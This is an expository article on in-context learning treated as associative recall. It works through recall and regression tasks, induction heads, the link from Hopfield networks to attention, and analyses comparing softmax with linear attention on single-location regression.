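# In-context learning as associative recall: regression tasks that require finding the relevant part of the prompt

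## What it means to recall from a prompt and then predict

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. The network stores what it learned in training in its weights, which are adjustable numbers. In-context learning is the use of examples or other information in the prompt to make predictions without changing those weights. If a model continues "gato → cat, perro → dog, pez →" with "fish", it has inferred from two examples what to do with the third word, without an instruction to translate.

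*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, drew wide attention to in-context learning. Its experiments compared prompts containing as many worked examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100, with prompts containing one example or only an instruction. Researchers have since used the term more broadly. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use it for the fall in a model's prediction error as a text gets longer, and measure it by comparing the error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) suggests that any nontrivial dependence of later tokens on earlier ones produces some form of it. In this broader sense, picking up a character's surname from three paragraphs back is in-context learning, even without worked examples.

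In one account of in-context learning, the model recalls the part of the prompt that a query picks out, then predicts from that part. This account is hard to check on ordinary text because nobody knows which earlier words a given prediction needs. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a rule of thumb to measure recall on a large text collection. A token counted as recalled if it completed a word pair that had already occurred in the same text and was not too common in the training data. Artificial tasks avoid this uncertainty because the designer decides which part of the prompt matters, surrounds it with parts that do not, and can often calculate the best possible answer.

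### Copying the answer

Associative recall means returning the item stored with a given cue. In the usual exercise, the prompt lists pairs, such as A 2 B 8 C 4, and then repeats one of the letters. If that letter is B, the right answer is 8, the number paired with B. The letters in the list are the keys, the numbers are the values, and the final B is the query.

The pairing changes from prompt to prompt. B may go with 8 in one prompt and with 3 in the next, so the network has to learn to look up the value in the prompt rather than memorize it. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of small synthetic tasks, includes both a recall task and a memorization task. In the memorization task, a table of 10,000 keys, each three tokens long, keeps the same values throughout, and the network has to store the table in its weights. Returning an item from such a table is in-weights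 recall.

The task is older than the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. In the version described in *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), a network sees a list of items, each a short sequence of binary vectors. It then sees one of the items again and must produce the one that came next in the list. *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (Ba, Hinton and colleagues, 2016) uses letters and digits instead. Given the string c9k8j3f1??c, the network must output 9, the digit that followed c.

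Later versions moved closer to real text. Arora and colleagues put many queries into one sequence, at varying positions and with a large vocabulary, because predicting a single passage often requires several lookups. For example, after a text explains that "Hakuna Matata" means "no worries", the model should predict "Matata" after a second "Hakuna" and "worries" after a second "no". The benchmark of Zuhri and colleagues includes variants that scatter meaningless tokens among the pairs, and others that use keys several tokens long, so the network must match the whole key before it answers. In all these versions, the answer is still copied verbatim from the prompt.

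### Fitting one function to the whole prompt

Regression means predicting a number from other numbers. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) presented it as a prompt. They drew a random function $f$ and some random inputs, then wrote out the pairs $x_1, f(x_1), \ldots, x_k, f(x_k)$ followed by a new input $x_{\text{query}}$. The network had to output $f(x_{\text{query}})$. Each prompt used a new function, so here too the weights could store a method but not the answers. They trained the network to minimize the squared error, the square of the difference between the prediction and the true value.

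In the simplest case, the function is linear, $f(x) = w^\top x$. Each input is a list of 20 random numbers, and the function multiplies each number by its own hidden coefficient and adds up the results. Each pair in the prompt gives one equation in the same 20 unknown coefficients, so 20 pairs are almost always enough to determine them. The best method for this problem is least squares, which uses every pair in the prompt to find the coefficients with the smallest total squared error.

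Garg and colleagues also list a cruder baseline that is closer to recall. It averages the outputs of the few examples whose inputs are nearest to the query. When the function is linear, this leaves most of the prompt unused, since an example far from the query is as informative about the coefficients as a nearby one.

### Finding the part that matters and computing from it

In a recall-and-predict task, the model must find the one part of the prompt that the answer depends on, then compute the answer from it. Copying also uses only one part of the prompt but requires no arithmetic, while pooled regression requires arithmetic on the whole prompt.

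A small case can be done by hand. The prompt holds six examples, each with a tag, an input and an output:

A: 1 → 3,  B: 2 → 10,  C: 1 → −2,  B: 1 → 5,  A: 2 → 6,  C: 2 → −4

and then the query B: 3 → ?. Each tag has a hidden multiplier, and every new prompt draws new multipliers. In both B examples the output is five times the input, so the answer is 15, a number that occurs nowhere in the prompt. Copying the output of a B example gives 10 or 5, with a squared error of 25 or 100. Pooling does badly as well. The single multiplier that fits all six examples best by least squares is 2 (the products of input and output add up to 30, the squared inputs to 15). It gives a prediction of 6 and a squared error of 81. The route that works has two stages:

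(prompt, query) → the two B examples → 15

Kawata and Suzuki (2026), in *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory*, state the general form. In simplified notation, write $P$ for the prompt, $q$ for the query and $P_{i^*}$ for the part that the query selects. The correct output $F$ then satisfies

$$F(P, q) = G(P_{i^*}, q)$$

for some function $G$ that does not involve the rest of the prompt. The answers in the training data may add random noise to this. One of their illustrations is a prompt made of many documents, with a query that points to one document and asks for its sentiment score.

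Both older tasks are limiting cases of the formula. In the copying task, $G$ returns the stored value unchanged. In the regression of Garg and colleagues, $P_{i^*}$ is the entire prompt, so the model doesn't have to search for the relevant part. Other tasks fall between these limits. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) uses single-location regression, where the relevant part is one token whose position varies from sequence to sequence. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) uses a task where the relevant part is an interrupted time series that the model has to resume.

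The two stages describe the task, but a network trained on it need not follow them. The training signal depends only on the final number and doesn't indicate where in the prompt to look, so the network could in principle reach a low error some other way.

Population risk is a predictor's expected error over the whole distribution of prompts and answers, rather than its error on a finite sample. It is judged against the Bayes risk, the lowest expected error that any predictor can reach when the data distribution is known. For squared error, the best predictor outputs the average of the answers that remain possible given the prompt, weighted by their probabilities.

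In the example above, the best achievable error is zero, since the tag and two noiseless examples determine the answer. If we delete the tag from the query and let all three tags be equally likely, the possible answers are 9, 15 and −6. Their average is 6, which happens to be the pooled prediction, and predicting it gives an expected squared error of (9 + 81 + 144) / 3 = 78. Without the tag, no predictor of any size can achieve a lower expected error on that prompt.

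### Attention as a lookup

A transformer uses attention to move information from one place in the prompt to another. Attention works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. A transformer for text converts each token into a vector learned during training and adds information about the token's position. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, used vectors with 512 entries. In regression tasks the data are already numbers, so inputs and outputs can go into the vectors more or less directly.

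The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. The words mean what they mean in the recall exercise. To update one token, attention compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens (in a language model, only those up to its own position). The dot product $q^\top k_i$ serves as a score for how well token $i$ matches. Softmax attention converts the scores into weights and returns a weighted average of the values:

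$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q^\top k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ compensates for that. The exponentials make all weights positive, and the denominator makes them add up to one. If one token's score is much higher than the others, that token receives almost all the weight.

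For the six tagged examples, suppose that the value of each example is its output divided by its input, so 5 for the B examples, 3 for A and −2 for C, and that the scores, after the division by $\sqrt{d}$, are $s$ for examples whose tag matches the query and 0 for the others. With $s = 0$, every example has weight 1/6, so the average multiplier is 2 and the prediction is 6, the same as the pooled answer. With $s = 2.08$ (the natural logarithm of 8), each B example has weight 0.4 and each of the others 0.05, so the average multiplier is 4.1 and the prediction is 12.3. With $s = 4.58$, the weights are 0.49 and 0.005, the prediction is 14.73, and the squared error is about 0.07. The same formula therefore pools the examples when the scores are equal and comes closer to recall as the gap between the scores grows. Training can widen this gap. Attention does only the recall here, and a later step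 still has to multiply the recalled number by the query's input, 3.

Linear attention drops the exponentials and the denominator, so each weight is a linear function of the score. Theorists like it because it avoids the softmax denominator, which complicates the mathematics by making each token's weight depend on every other token's score. Duranthon and colleagues use the weight $1 + s$, which is approximately $\exp(s)$ when $s$ is close to zero. These weights can be negative, and their sum is not fixed. If the prompt contained four B examples instead of two, their contribution to the output would double, whereas softmax attention with a large $s$ would still return an average close to 5.

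"Linear attention" is also the name of a different method, which can cause confusion. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) replaces the exponential with a different measure of similarity, $\varphi(q)^\top \varphi(k)$ for some chosen function $\varphi$, but keeps the denominator. This method is called linear because its computing time grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. "Kernelized attention" is a less ambiguous name for it.

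### The two steps of an induction head

In the earlier example, A 2 B 8 C 4 followed by B, attention from the final B can easily give a high weight to the earlier B because the two tokens are identical. This helps little, because the value at that position represents B, and the answer, 8, is the next token. The vector for 8 contains nothing at first that connects it with B.

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. (A head is one copy of the attention operation with its own matrices; a transformer layer runs several side by side.) Olsson and colleagues describe how it relies on a partner in an earlier layer:

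1. A previous-token head gives its weight, at every position, to the token just before, and copies information about that token forward. The vector for 8 now also contains the fact that B came before it, and the vector for 4 contains the same fact about C.
2. The induction head compares the final B with this added information. The key at 8 matches, 8 receives the weight, and the head raises the probability that the next token is 8.

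The mechanism needs two layers because step 2 uses the output of step 1. It works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so it is an algorithm rather than a table of common phrases. When run repeatedly, it reproduces whole sequences. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely, then "on", then "the". Olsson and colleagues also propose a looser version that matches similar tokens, such as a word and its translation, and produces output similar to the earlier continuation. How much of in-context learning in large models depends on such heads is an empirical question.

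A strictly defined induction head ends by copying. Copying alone is not enough for the tagged examples, because the network still has to pair the matching outputs with their inputs, derive the multiplier and apply it to 3.

### From Hopfield networks to attention

Long before language models, neural network researchers studied memories that are searched by content rather than by a numbered address. A Hopfield network, which John Hopfield described in 1982, stores patterns of binary values in the connections between its units. It starts from a query pattern, such as a damaged copy of a stored one, and changes it step by step to lower a quantity called the energy. It stops at the stored pattern most similar to the query, or at a blend of several similar ones.

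Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, connect this model to the transformer. For a query $\xi$ and stored patterns $x_i$, the classical energy is $-\sum_i F(\xi^\top x_i)$ with $F(z) = z^2$. A square separates an excellent match from a mediocre one only weakly, and patterns soon get in each other's way: a network for patterns with $d$ entries can store about $0.138\,d$ random ones, even with allowance for small errors. Steeper functions do better. With $F(z) = z^n$ the capacity grows like $d^{\,n-1}$, and with an exponential it reaches $2^{d/2}$. Ramsauer and colleagues extended the exponential version from binary to continuous values, and obtained the update rule

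$$\xi^{\text{new}} = \sum_i p_i x_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \xi^\top x_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta\, \xi^\top x_j)}$$

which is softmax attention with the stored patterns as keys and $\beta$ in the place of $1/\sqrt{d}$. A transformer adds one thing, a separate value for each key, where the Hopfield network returns the pattern itself. The update can settle on a single pattern, on the average of a group of similar patterns, or on the average of all of them. The worked example showed the last two: a blend of all six examples at $s = 0$, and something close to the average of the two B examples at $s = 4.58$.

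Attention without exponentials has a similar origin. Besides its ordinary weights, the network of Ba and colleagues has a matrix of "fast weights". At every step, the network adds the outer product of its current state with itself to this matrix and shrinks the older contributions. Multiplying the matrix by a new state gives a sum of the earlier states, each weighted by its dot product with the new one and reduced according to its age. Without the reduction for age, this is linear attention over the earlier states. These equivalences between formulas show that an attention layer can serve as an associative memory, but not whether a given trained network uses it as one.

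### What marks the relevant part, and what it contains

The way the relevant token is marked determines whether a network can learn in training how to find it or needs information from the prompt. In single-location regression, the token is marked by a hidden direction that is the same in every sequence, so a network can learn that direction in training and needs no query. Daniels and colleagues instead reassign the labels for every prompt, so the network can learn which label belongs to which time series only from the prompt.

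| What marks the relevant part | How a model can find it | What the task may have it recall |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed feature, the same in every prompt | Learn the feature in training, then check each token for it | One token |
| Similarity to the query | Compare the query with every example in the prompt | One example, or the average of several close ones |
| A label assigned in the prompt | Match the label in the query with the same label earlier in the prompt | One token (the copying form), a whole distribution of tokens, or a time series to continue |

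## Finding one informative token at an unknown place

The easiest recall-and-predict task to analyze has one relevant token, which is marked the same way in every prompt. *Attention Layers Provably Solve Single-Location Regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) motivates it with a problem from sentiment analysis. A text contains a question and an answer, and the model has to judge the sentiment of the answer only. In "Did you like the soup? It was awful", the word "awful" decides the label. Replacing it with "lovely" flips the label, while the positive word "like" in the question has no influence. The position of the deciding word varies from text to text.

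### The task

In single-location regression, a sequence has $L$ tokens, and each token is a vector of $d$ random numbers. One token, at a hidden position $J$, determines the output $Y$:

$$X_J \sim \mathcal N\!\left(\sqrt{d/2}\;k^*,\ \gamma^2 I\right),\qquad X_\ell \sim \mathcal N(0, I)\ \text{ for } \ell \neq J,\qquad Y = X_J^\top v^* + \xi$$

Here $\mathcal N(m, S)$ is a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and covariance $S$. The uninformative tokens are noise with mean zero. The informative token has variance $\gamma^2$ in each entry, and its mean lies at a distance of $\sqrt{d/2}$ from zero in the direction $k^*$. The output is the component of this token along a second direction, $v^*$, plus noise $\xi$. Both directions are perpendicular unit vectors that are the same in every sequence, so a network has to find only $J$ anew each time.

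In the soup example, $k^*$ would represent "mood word in the answer" and $v^*$ would represent good versus bad. The word "like" has a large component along $v^*$ but is still uninformative because it lacks the $k^*$ mark. With $\gamma^2 = 1/2$, informative and uninformative tokens have the same squared length on average, which removes the easy shortcut of telling them apart by length.

### Why ordinary regression fails

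A first idea is to write the tokens one after another as a single list of $Ld$ numbers and fit a linear regression to it. Such a regression has one set of coefficients for position 1, another for position 2 and so on, and uses the same ones in every sequence. Suppose the informative token is equally likely to stand at any of ten positions. Position 3 then matters in one sequence out of ten and contributes only noise in the other nine, so the best compromise is a small coefficient everywhere. For a uniformly random position, Marion and colleagues find that the best linear regression has the risk

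$$R_{\text{lin}} = \varepsilon^2 + \gamma^2 - \frac{\gamma^4}{\gamma^2 + L - 1}$$

where $\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise $\xi$. Take $\gamma^2 = 1/2$, $L = 10$ and no noise. The best coefficient along $v^*$ is about 0.053 at every position, where a regression that knew the position would use 1. The risk is $0.5 - 0.25/9.5 \approx 0.474$. A predictor that ignores the sequence and always outputs zero has a risk of 0.5. With 100 tokens the regression reaches 0.4975, so almost nothing remains of its advantage.

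Sparse regression methods such as the lasso do not help here. They set most coefficients to zero, but the same coefficients are nonzero for every sequence, while the informative position changes between sequences. If the position were fixed, the task would be a standard linear regression and the risk would drop to $\varepsilon^2$.

### From an oracle to an attention head

Someone who knew both directions could solve the task in two stages: compute the component of every token along $k^*$, pick the token with the largest one (the "argmax"), and output that token's component along $v^*$. A network has to learn the directions by gradient descent, and picking a maximum gives it nothing to work with, because a small change in $k$ usually leaves the choice of token unchanged. Replacing the hard choice with softmax weights makes the predictor smooth:

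$$\hat Y = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} a_\ell\, X_\ell^\top v, \qquad a_\ell = \frac{\exp(\lambda X_\ell^\top k)}{\sum_j \exp(\lambda X_j^\top k)}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how sharply the weights favor the highest score.

This formula is the output of an attention head at one particular token. Text classifiers often put an extra "classification token" in front of the text and make their prediction from that token's output. Since this token is the same in every text, its query vector in the first layer is also the same. The score of token $\ell$ is then the dot product of $X_\ell$ with one fixed vector, which serves as $k$, and the value matrix supplies $v$. The formula can omit the outputs at the other positions because they don't affect the prediction in a model with a single attention layer, though they would in a deeper model.

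Marion and colleagues also replace softmax with the error function erf to avoid the softmax denominator. Erf is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and passes through 0. Each token's weight is now $\operatorname{erf}(\lambda X_\ell^\top k)$, which doesn't depend on the other tokens.

With the correct directions, the informative token has a score of about $\lambda\sqrt{d/2}$, and if that is large, its weight is close to 1. The other tokens have scores of size $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is small, their weights are small and of random sign, so their contributions partly cancel, leaving an error of order $\lambda\sqrt{L}$. The informative token's score is large and this error is small when $1/\lambda^2$ is much larger than $L$ and much smaller than $d$. In that limit, the risk tends to $\varepsilon^2$, the lowest possible value. For the example above, with $\lambda = d^{-0.4}$, the paper's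 formula gives a risk of about 0.28 for tokens with 100 entries and about 0.007 for tokens with 10,000, compared with 0.474 for the linear regression in both cases. The paper also proves that gradient descent finds the two directions from suitable starting points.

Dohmatob (2025), in *Understanding Softmax Attention Layers*, returned to the same task with the real softmax in place of erf.

### The best possible predictor is a softmax

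Duranthon and colleagues make the task more flexible by letting the signal strength $\nu$ take any value and the length $L$ vary from sequence to sequence. The mean of the informative token lies at distance $\sqrt{\nu}$ from zero (Marion and colleagues have $\nu = d/2$). All tokens have variance 1, and the output has no noise, since noise would add the same constant to every risk. A predictor that always outputs zero then has a risk of 1.

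They study a second way to mark the informative token. In the "spiked" version just described, that token comes from a different distribution than the others. In the maximum-correlation version, all tokens come from the same distribution, and one is then chosen at random to be informative, with probability proportional to $\exp(\nu \chi_\ell)$, where $\chi_\ell$ is the component of token $\ell$ along $k^*$. As $\nu$ grows, the token with the largest component becomes increasingly likely to be chosen.

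Suppose a predictor knows $k^*$ and $v^*$. It still doesn't know the position, but it can compute the probability $p_\ell$ that token $\ell$ is the informative one. The best prediction under squared error is the average of the possible answers, $\sum_\ell p_\ell z_\ell$, where $z_\ell$ is the component of token $\ell$ along $v^*$. If the informative token is in fact token $\ell$, the expected squared error is $1 - 2p_\ell + \sum_j p_j^2$, because the $z$'s are independent and have variance 1. Averaging over $\ell$ with the probabilities $p_\ell$ gives the Bayes risk:

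$$\mathcal E_{\text{Bayes}} = 1 - \mathbb E\Big[\sum_\ell p_\ell^2\Big]$$

Duranthon and colleagues write it in terms of a weight function $g_\nu(\ell, \chi)$, which describes how the marking changes the probability of a sequence. Since $p_\ell = g_\nu(\ell,\chi)/\sum_j g_\nu(j,\chi)$, the two formulas agree.

The remaining step is to compute $p_\ell$. A value $\chi$ is $\exp(\sqrt\nu\,\chi - \nu/2)$ times as probable under a Gaussian with mean $\sqrt\nu$ as under one with mean zero. The factor $\exp(-\nu/2)$ is the same for all tokens and cancels, so that

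$$p_\ell = \frac{\exp(\sqrt\nu\,\chi_\ell)}{\sum_j \exp(\sqrt\nu\,\chi_j)}$$

which is a softmax. An attention head with $k$ equal to $\sqrt\nu\,k^*$ and $v$ equal to $v^*$ therefore computes exactly the best possible prediction, for any distribution of lengths. In the maximum-correlation version, the probabilities have this form by definition, with $\nu$ in the place of $\sqrt\nu$.

For example, if $\nu = 4$ and three tokens have components 2.1, 0.3 and −0.5 along $k^*$, their scores are 4.2, 0.6 and −1, and their softmax weights are 0.968, 0.026 and 0.005. The expected squared error on this sequence is $1 - 0.938 \approx 0.06$.

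### Where linear attention loses

Linear attention gives token $\ell$ a weight proportional to $1 + m\chi_\ell$, with $m$ learned. Without the 1, the gradient would vanish at a random starting point and training would start slowly. For the same three tokens, the best linear attention has weights of 0.67, 0.25 and 0.06, and its expected squared error is about 0.20. A weight that rises linearly cannot be close to 1 for a component of 2.1 and close to 0 for all the values noise commonly produces.

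In the spiked version with a fixed length, Duranthon and colleagues obtain the minimal risk

$$E_{\text{lin}} = 1 - \frac{L + \nu(L-1)}{L^2 + \nu(L-1)} = \frac{L(L-1)}{L^2 + \nu(L-1)}$$

which for strong signals is about $L/\nu$. (Their paper prints the limit as $L/((L-1)\nu)$, which agrees with the formula only for $L = 2$.) The risk of softmax attention falls exponentially in $\nu$. With two tokens, the values are:

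| Signal strength $\nu$ | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.143 | 0.019 |
| 40 | 0.045 | 0.000006 |

The formula for linear attention assumes that $k$ has no component along $v^*$ and that $v$ has none along $k^*$. Predictors that mix the two directions can get stuck in other minima. The other minima found in a numerical search had a higher risk.

The difference is larger in the maximum-correlation version. When the informative token is always the one with the largest component, softmax attention with a very large $\lambda$ finds it every time and has zero risk at any length. The risk of linear attention is $1 - (1 + f(L)^2)/L$, where $f(L)$ is the expected maximum of $L$ standard Gaussian numbers. This risk is 0.34 for two tokens, 0.66 for ten and 0.93 for a hundred. Because $f(L)$ grows so slowly, linear attention is hardly better than predicting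 zero when $L$ is large.

Linear attention also cannot adjust its weights to the sequence length, a weakness unrelated to exponentials. Let $\nu = 0$, so that the tokens contain no information about the position, and let the length be 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The best prediction is the plain average of the $z$'s. Its risk is 0 with one token, 1/2 with two and 2/3 with three, so the overall risk is $(0 + 1/2 + 2/3)/3 \approx 0.389$. Softmax attention achieves this by giving all tokens equal scores, because its denominator then divides by the number of tokens. Linear attention has to give each token the same weight $w$ at every length. Its risk at length $L$ is $1 - 2w + w^2 L$, which averages to $1 - 2w + 2w^2$ and reaches its minimum of 0.5 at $w = 1/2$. This weight is too small for a single token (risk 0.25) and too large for three (risk 0.75). If all sequences had two tokens, both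 kinds of attention would reach a risk of 0.5.

### Two functions in between

To separate the effect of the exponential from that of the denominator, Duranthon and colleagues tried two other weightings. The first is strongly nonlinear but has no denominator, and computes each weight separately as $1 + \operatorname{erf}(c + \chi_\ell)$, with a learned shift $c$. The second keeps the denominator but replaces the exponential with the gentler softplus function $\log(1 + e^x)$, which is close to zero for very negative scores and close to $x$ for large positive ones. Neither risk has a closed formula, so they minimized both numerically. Both risks fell between those of linear and softmax attention. Varying lengths hurt the erf version but not the softplus version, as expected from the calculation with one, two and three tokens.

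Softplus works poorly on long sequences because the weights on the uninformative tokens add up. Suppose the informative token has a component of 5 along $k^*$, and of the nine other tokens, four have a component of 1 and five have −1. However much the network scales up the scores, the softplus weight of the informative token stays below 5/9, because softplus grows only in proportion to the score when scores are large. With softmax, the weight is already 0.999 when the scores are twice the components.

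The shortfall of erf is consistent with Marion and colleagues' proof that an erf predictor is asymptotically optimal, because the two results assume different signal strengths. Marion and colleagues let the signal grow with the dimension, $\nu = d/2$, and require $L$ to be much smaller than $d$, so the informative token stands out by far more than $\sqrt L$. Duranthon and colleagues hold $\nu$ fixed.

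Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, show that softmax attention can detect a signal much weaker than the $\sqrt L$ scale that linear classifiers need, where $L$ is the number of tokens. The model has to distinguish positive sequences, in which a few tokens are shifted by a distance $\theta$ along a hidden direction, from negative sequences, which contain only noise. An example is an image cut into patches, a few of which may show a small lesion. As the sequences get longer, softmax attention can classify without error if $\theta$ stays above $\sqrt{2\log L}$ by some fixed factor. This threshold is about the size of the largest noise value among $L$ tokens. If a fixed S-shaped function computes each attention weight separately, $\theta$ has to grow faster than $\sqrt L$. When it grows more slowly, the classifier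 does no better than always guessing the more common label. The same holds for linear classifiers, whether they average the tokens or concatenate them. For $L = 10{,}000$, $\sqrt{2\log L}$ is about 4.3 and $\sqrt L$ is 100.

The reason is that a fixed function gives every noise token some weight, and the noise of $L$ such tokens adds up to order $\sqrt L$. The result does not rule out a function whose threshold rises with the length of the sequence, roughly as $\sqrt{2\log L}$, which would suppress the noise tokens without a denominator. A softmax makes this adjustment automatically in each sequence.

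At the signal strength that Marion and colleagues chose, even linear attention does well. Their reasoning relies on the flat part of the S-curve, so, as they remark, it would not hold for a linear function. But linear attention can give each token the weight $\sqrt{2/d}\;X_\ell^\top k^*$. The informative token then has a weight close to 1, the other tokens have weights of size $\sqrt{2/d}$, and the total error is about $2L/d$. For $d = 10{,}000$ and $L = 10$, that is about 0.002, below the erf predictor's 0.007 with $\lambda = d^{-0.4}$. The original task thus separates attention from linear regression on the whole sequence, but separating one kind of attention from another requires the weaker signals of the later papers.

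### Sequences that are too long for the signal

If $\nu$ is fixed and $L$ grows, softmax attention eventually fails too. The informative token contributes about $e^{\nu}$ to the denominator, and the noise tokens together contribute about $L e^{\nu/2}$. These contributions are equal when $\sqrt\nu = \sqrt{2\log L}$, the threshold that Barnfield and colleagues found for classification. In longer sequences, the noise tokens get most of the attention weight. In the spiked version of the task, softmax computes the best possible prediction at every length, and it fails because too many noise tokens look informative by chance.

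Softmax attention and linear attention can then become hard to tell apart. *Attention-based PCA* (2026) shows that when all tokens come from one Gaussian distribution and the prompt is infinitely long, softmax attention acts as a linear operator. This is because reweighting a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$ by $\exp(q^\top x)$ moves its mean to $\Sigma q$, which is linear in the query $q$. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) develops the same idea. These results concern averages over many similar tokens, with no single token to find. They still limit the claim that softmax is better, since its advantage depends on a signal strong enough, for the given prompt length, to make one token stand out from the rest.

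### Learning from a limited number of sequences

The comparisons of risk so far assume that the network has found the best values of $k$ and $v$. In practice, it has to estimate both vectors from $N$ training sequences, whose tokens have dimension $d$. Duranthon and colleagues ask how good the result is when $N$ and $d are both large, with a fixed ratio $\alpha = N/d$. Their predictor minimizes the squared error on the training sequences plus a penalty on large weights.

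Duranthon and colleagues get the answer from the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials. It replaces the average of a logarithm, which is hard to compute, with an average over $n$ copies of the system, then extends the resulting formula from whole numbers $n$ to the limit $n = 0$. Nobody has justified that last step in general. Mathematicians have later proved many of the method's predictions, but the formula for this task is still unproved. Duranthon and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that a proof is possible along the lines of recent work on simpler models. The results on population risk, including the optimality of softmax, do not depend on the replica method.

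To check the prediction, they also trained both kinds of attention on sequences of three tokens, using a standard optimizer and random starting points. The measured risks agreed closely with the formula. Softmax attention had a lower risk than linear attention in every setting they tried. It no longer reached the lowest risk possible for the amount of data, though the gap closed as $\alpha$ grew.

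Part of that gap may be impossible for any practical method to close. In the noiseless task, the replica calculation predicts that about as many sequences as dimensions ($\alpha = 1$) contain enough information to determine $v^*$. But over a range of $\alpha$ above 1, an iterative algorithm that starts with no information about $v^*$ gets stuck at a worse solution. This "hard phase" is wider for longer sequences and narrower for stronger signals. Similar phases occur in other problems where most coefficients are zero, and a single-location task is such a problem if one writes the sequence as one long list.

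When $\nu = 0$, the tokens give no hint of the position, but $v^*$ can still be learned from the training data because each training sequence comes with its answer. If the current estimate of $v^*$ points slightly toward $v^*$, the token whose component along the estimate is closest to the answer is more likely to be the informative one. Giving such tokens more weight improves the estimate, and the step can be repeated. A new sequence has no answer to compare with, so the predictor has to use the average of all tokens.

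Barnfield and colleagues also show, in their rigorous finite-data analysis, that the attention classifier can do worse than a linear one, even with unlimited data for its final layer. This can happen when the attention vector is poorly aligned with the hidden direction, for example because of too little data or badly chosen step sizes. The classifier then concentrates on the wrong tokens, and averaging over all tokens would be safer.

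### How much the data model builds in

Softmax is optimal in these tasks because the probability that a token is informative follows an exponential rule. The theorem of Duranthon and colleagues requires the ratio $g_\nu(\ell,\chi)/g_\nu(j,\chi)$ to equal $\exp(c\,(\chi_\ell - \chi_j))$ for some constant $c$. The maximum-correlation version is defined with this exponential form. In the spiked version, the form follows from the Gaussian noise, provided that informative and uninformative tokens have the same variance. The original task with $\gamma^2 = 1/2$ violates the condition because the probability also depends on the token's norm, though this hardly matters with a signal as strong as $d/2$. If the noise along $k^*$ had the heavier tails of a Laplace distribution, the evidence in favor of a token would stop growing once its component along $k^*$ exceeded the size of the shift, and a softmax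 of that component would give too much weight to the most extreme tokens.

One can construct a task to suit almost any weighting. For example, suppose the informative token is chosen at random with probability proportional to the softplus of its component. Normalized softplus attention then computes the exact probabilities and attains the Bayes risk, while softmax attention does not. The theorem is about a match between the attention function and the data, and by itself it is not evidence that such a match holds for the data that language models process.

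Other parts of the comparison depend less on the choice of data. Varying lengths cause a loss for linear attention even without any signal, and any weighting with a denominator avoids it. The advantage of a steep function over a gentle one should also hold for other noise, as long as large components are strong evidence. A Gaussian shift is also a natural first model of a linear feature in a network's internal vectors, and Marion and colleagues cite many studies that have found such features. So the case for normalization is stronger than the case for the exponential in particular.

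Another limitation, for recall, is that both papers fix $k^*$, so the classification token's query is the same for every prompt. Duranthon and colleagues list the lack of a learnable query as a limitation of their setting. The prompt determines where the informative token is, but not what makes a token informative. A language model that reads "B" and has to find what the prompt paired with B needs a query that depends on the prompt.

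### Several tokens and changing marks

Other studies relax some of these assumptions. Sanford and colleagues studied sparse token selection in 2023, before the work on single-location regression. In this task, the output is the average of $R$ tokens, and the selection changes from input to input. According to Barnfield and colleagues, a fully connected network needs a number of hidden units proportional to the length $L$, while attention needs a size proportional only to $R$, and later work showed that gradient-based training can find the solution. Duranthon and colleagues cite concurrent work by Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, who compare softmax with linear attention on classification from examples in the prompt.

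In *Diagonalized Attention for Individualized Regression*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) allow several informative tokens, sequences of different lengths, and dependence between tokens, as in real text. They require only that the informative tokens follow the same distributions in all sequences. Ordinary attention computes a score for every pair of tokens. Their version applies the softmax only to each token's score with itself, and uses one head for each informative token. This score is a quadratic function of the token's vector, so it can respond to the vector's length as well as its direction. They prove that suitable weights exist if the scores of informative tokens are clearly separated from the rest, but not that training finds these weights. On real sentiment data, their method classified more accurately than standard attention, and the tokens it picked out were recognizable mood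 words.

In *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026), the mark on the informative token varies between sequences. It is a mixture of several hidden directions, which are the same for all sequences, in proportions that differ from one sequence to the next. The model has to return the marked token. With the standard softmax, it is generally not optimal to use the natural solution of giving each direction its own attention head and averaging the heads.

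In an example with ten tokens and two heads, the mark lies along the direction of head 1. Head 1 gives the informative token a score of 8 and the others 0, so its softmax weight for that token is 0.997. Head 2 detects no mark and gives each token a weight of 0.1. The average weight on the informative token is therefore about 0.55, and the rest is noise, almost all from head 2. This happens because each head's softmax weights must sum to 1, even when the head detects nothing. Sagitova and colleagues propose a "Bayes-softmax", in which all heads share one denominator. Head 2 then has almost no influence, the informative token gets a weight of 0.994, and in their setting the method can reach the Bayes risk. They also considered a smaller change from earlier work, adding a constant to each head's denominator, which lets a head's total weight fall below 1. Fixed output weights cannot reliably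 suppress the uninformative head, because head 2 may be the useful one in the next sequence.

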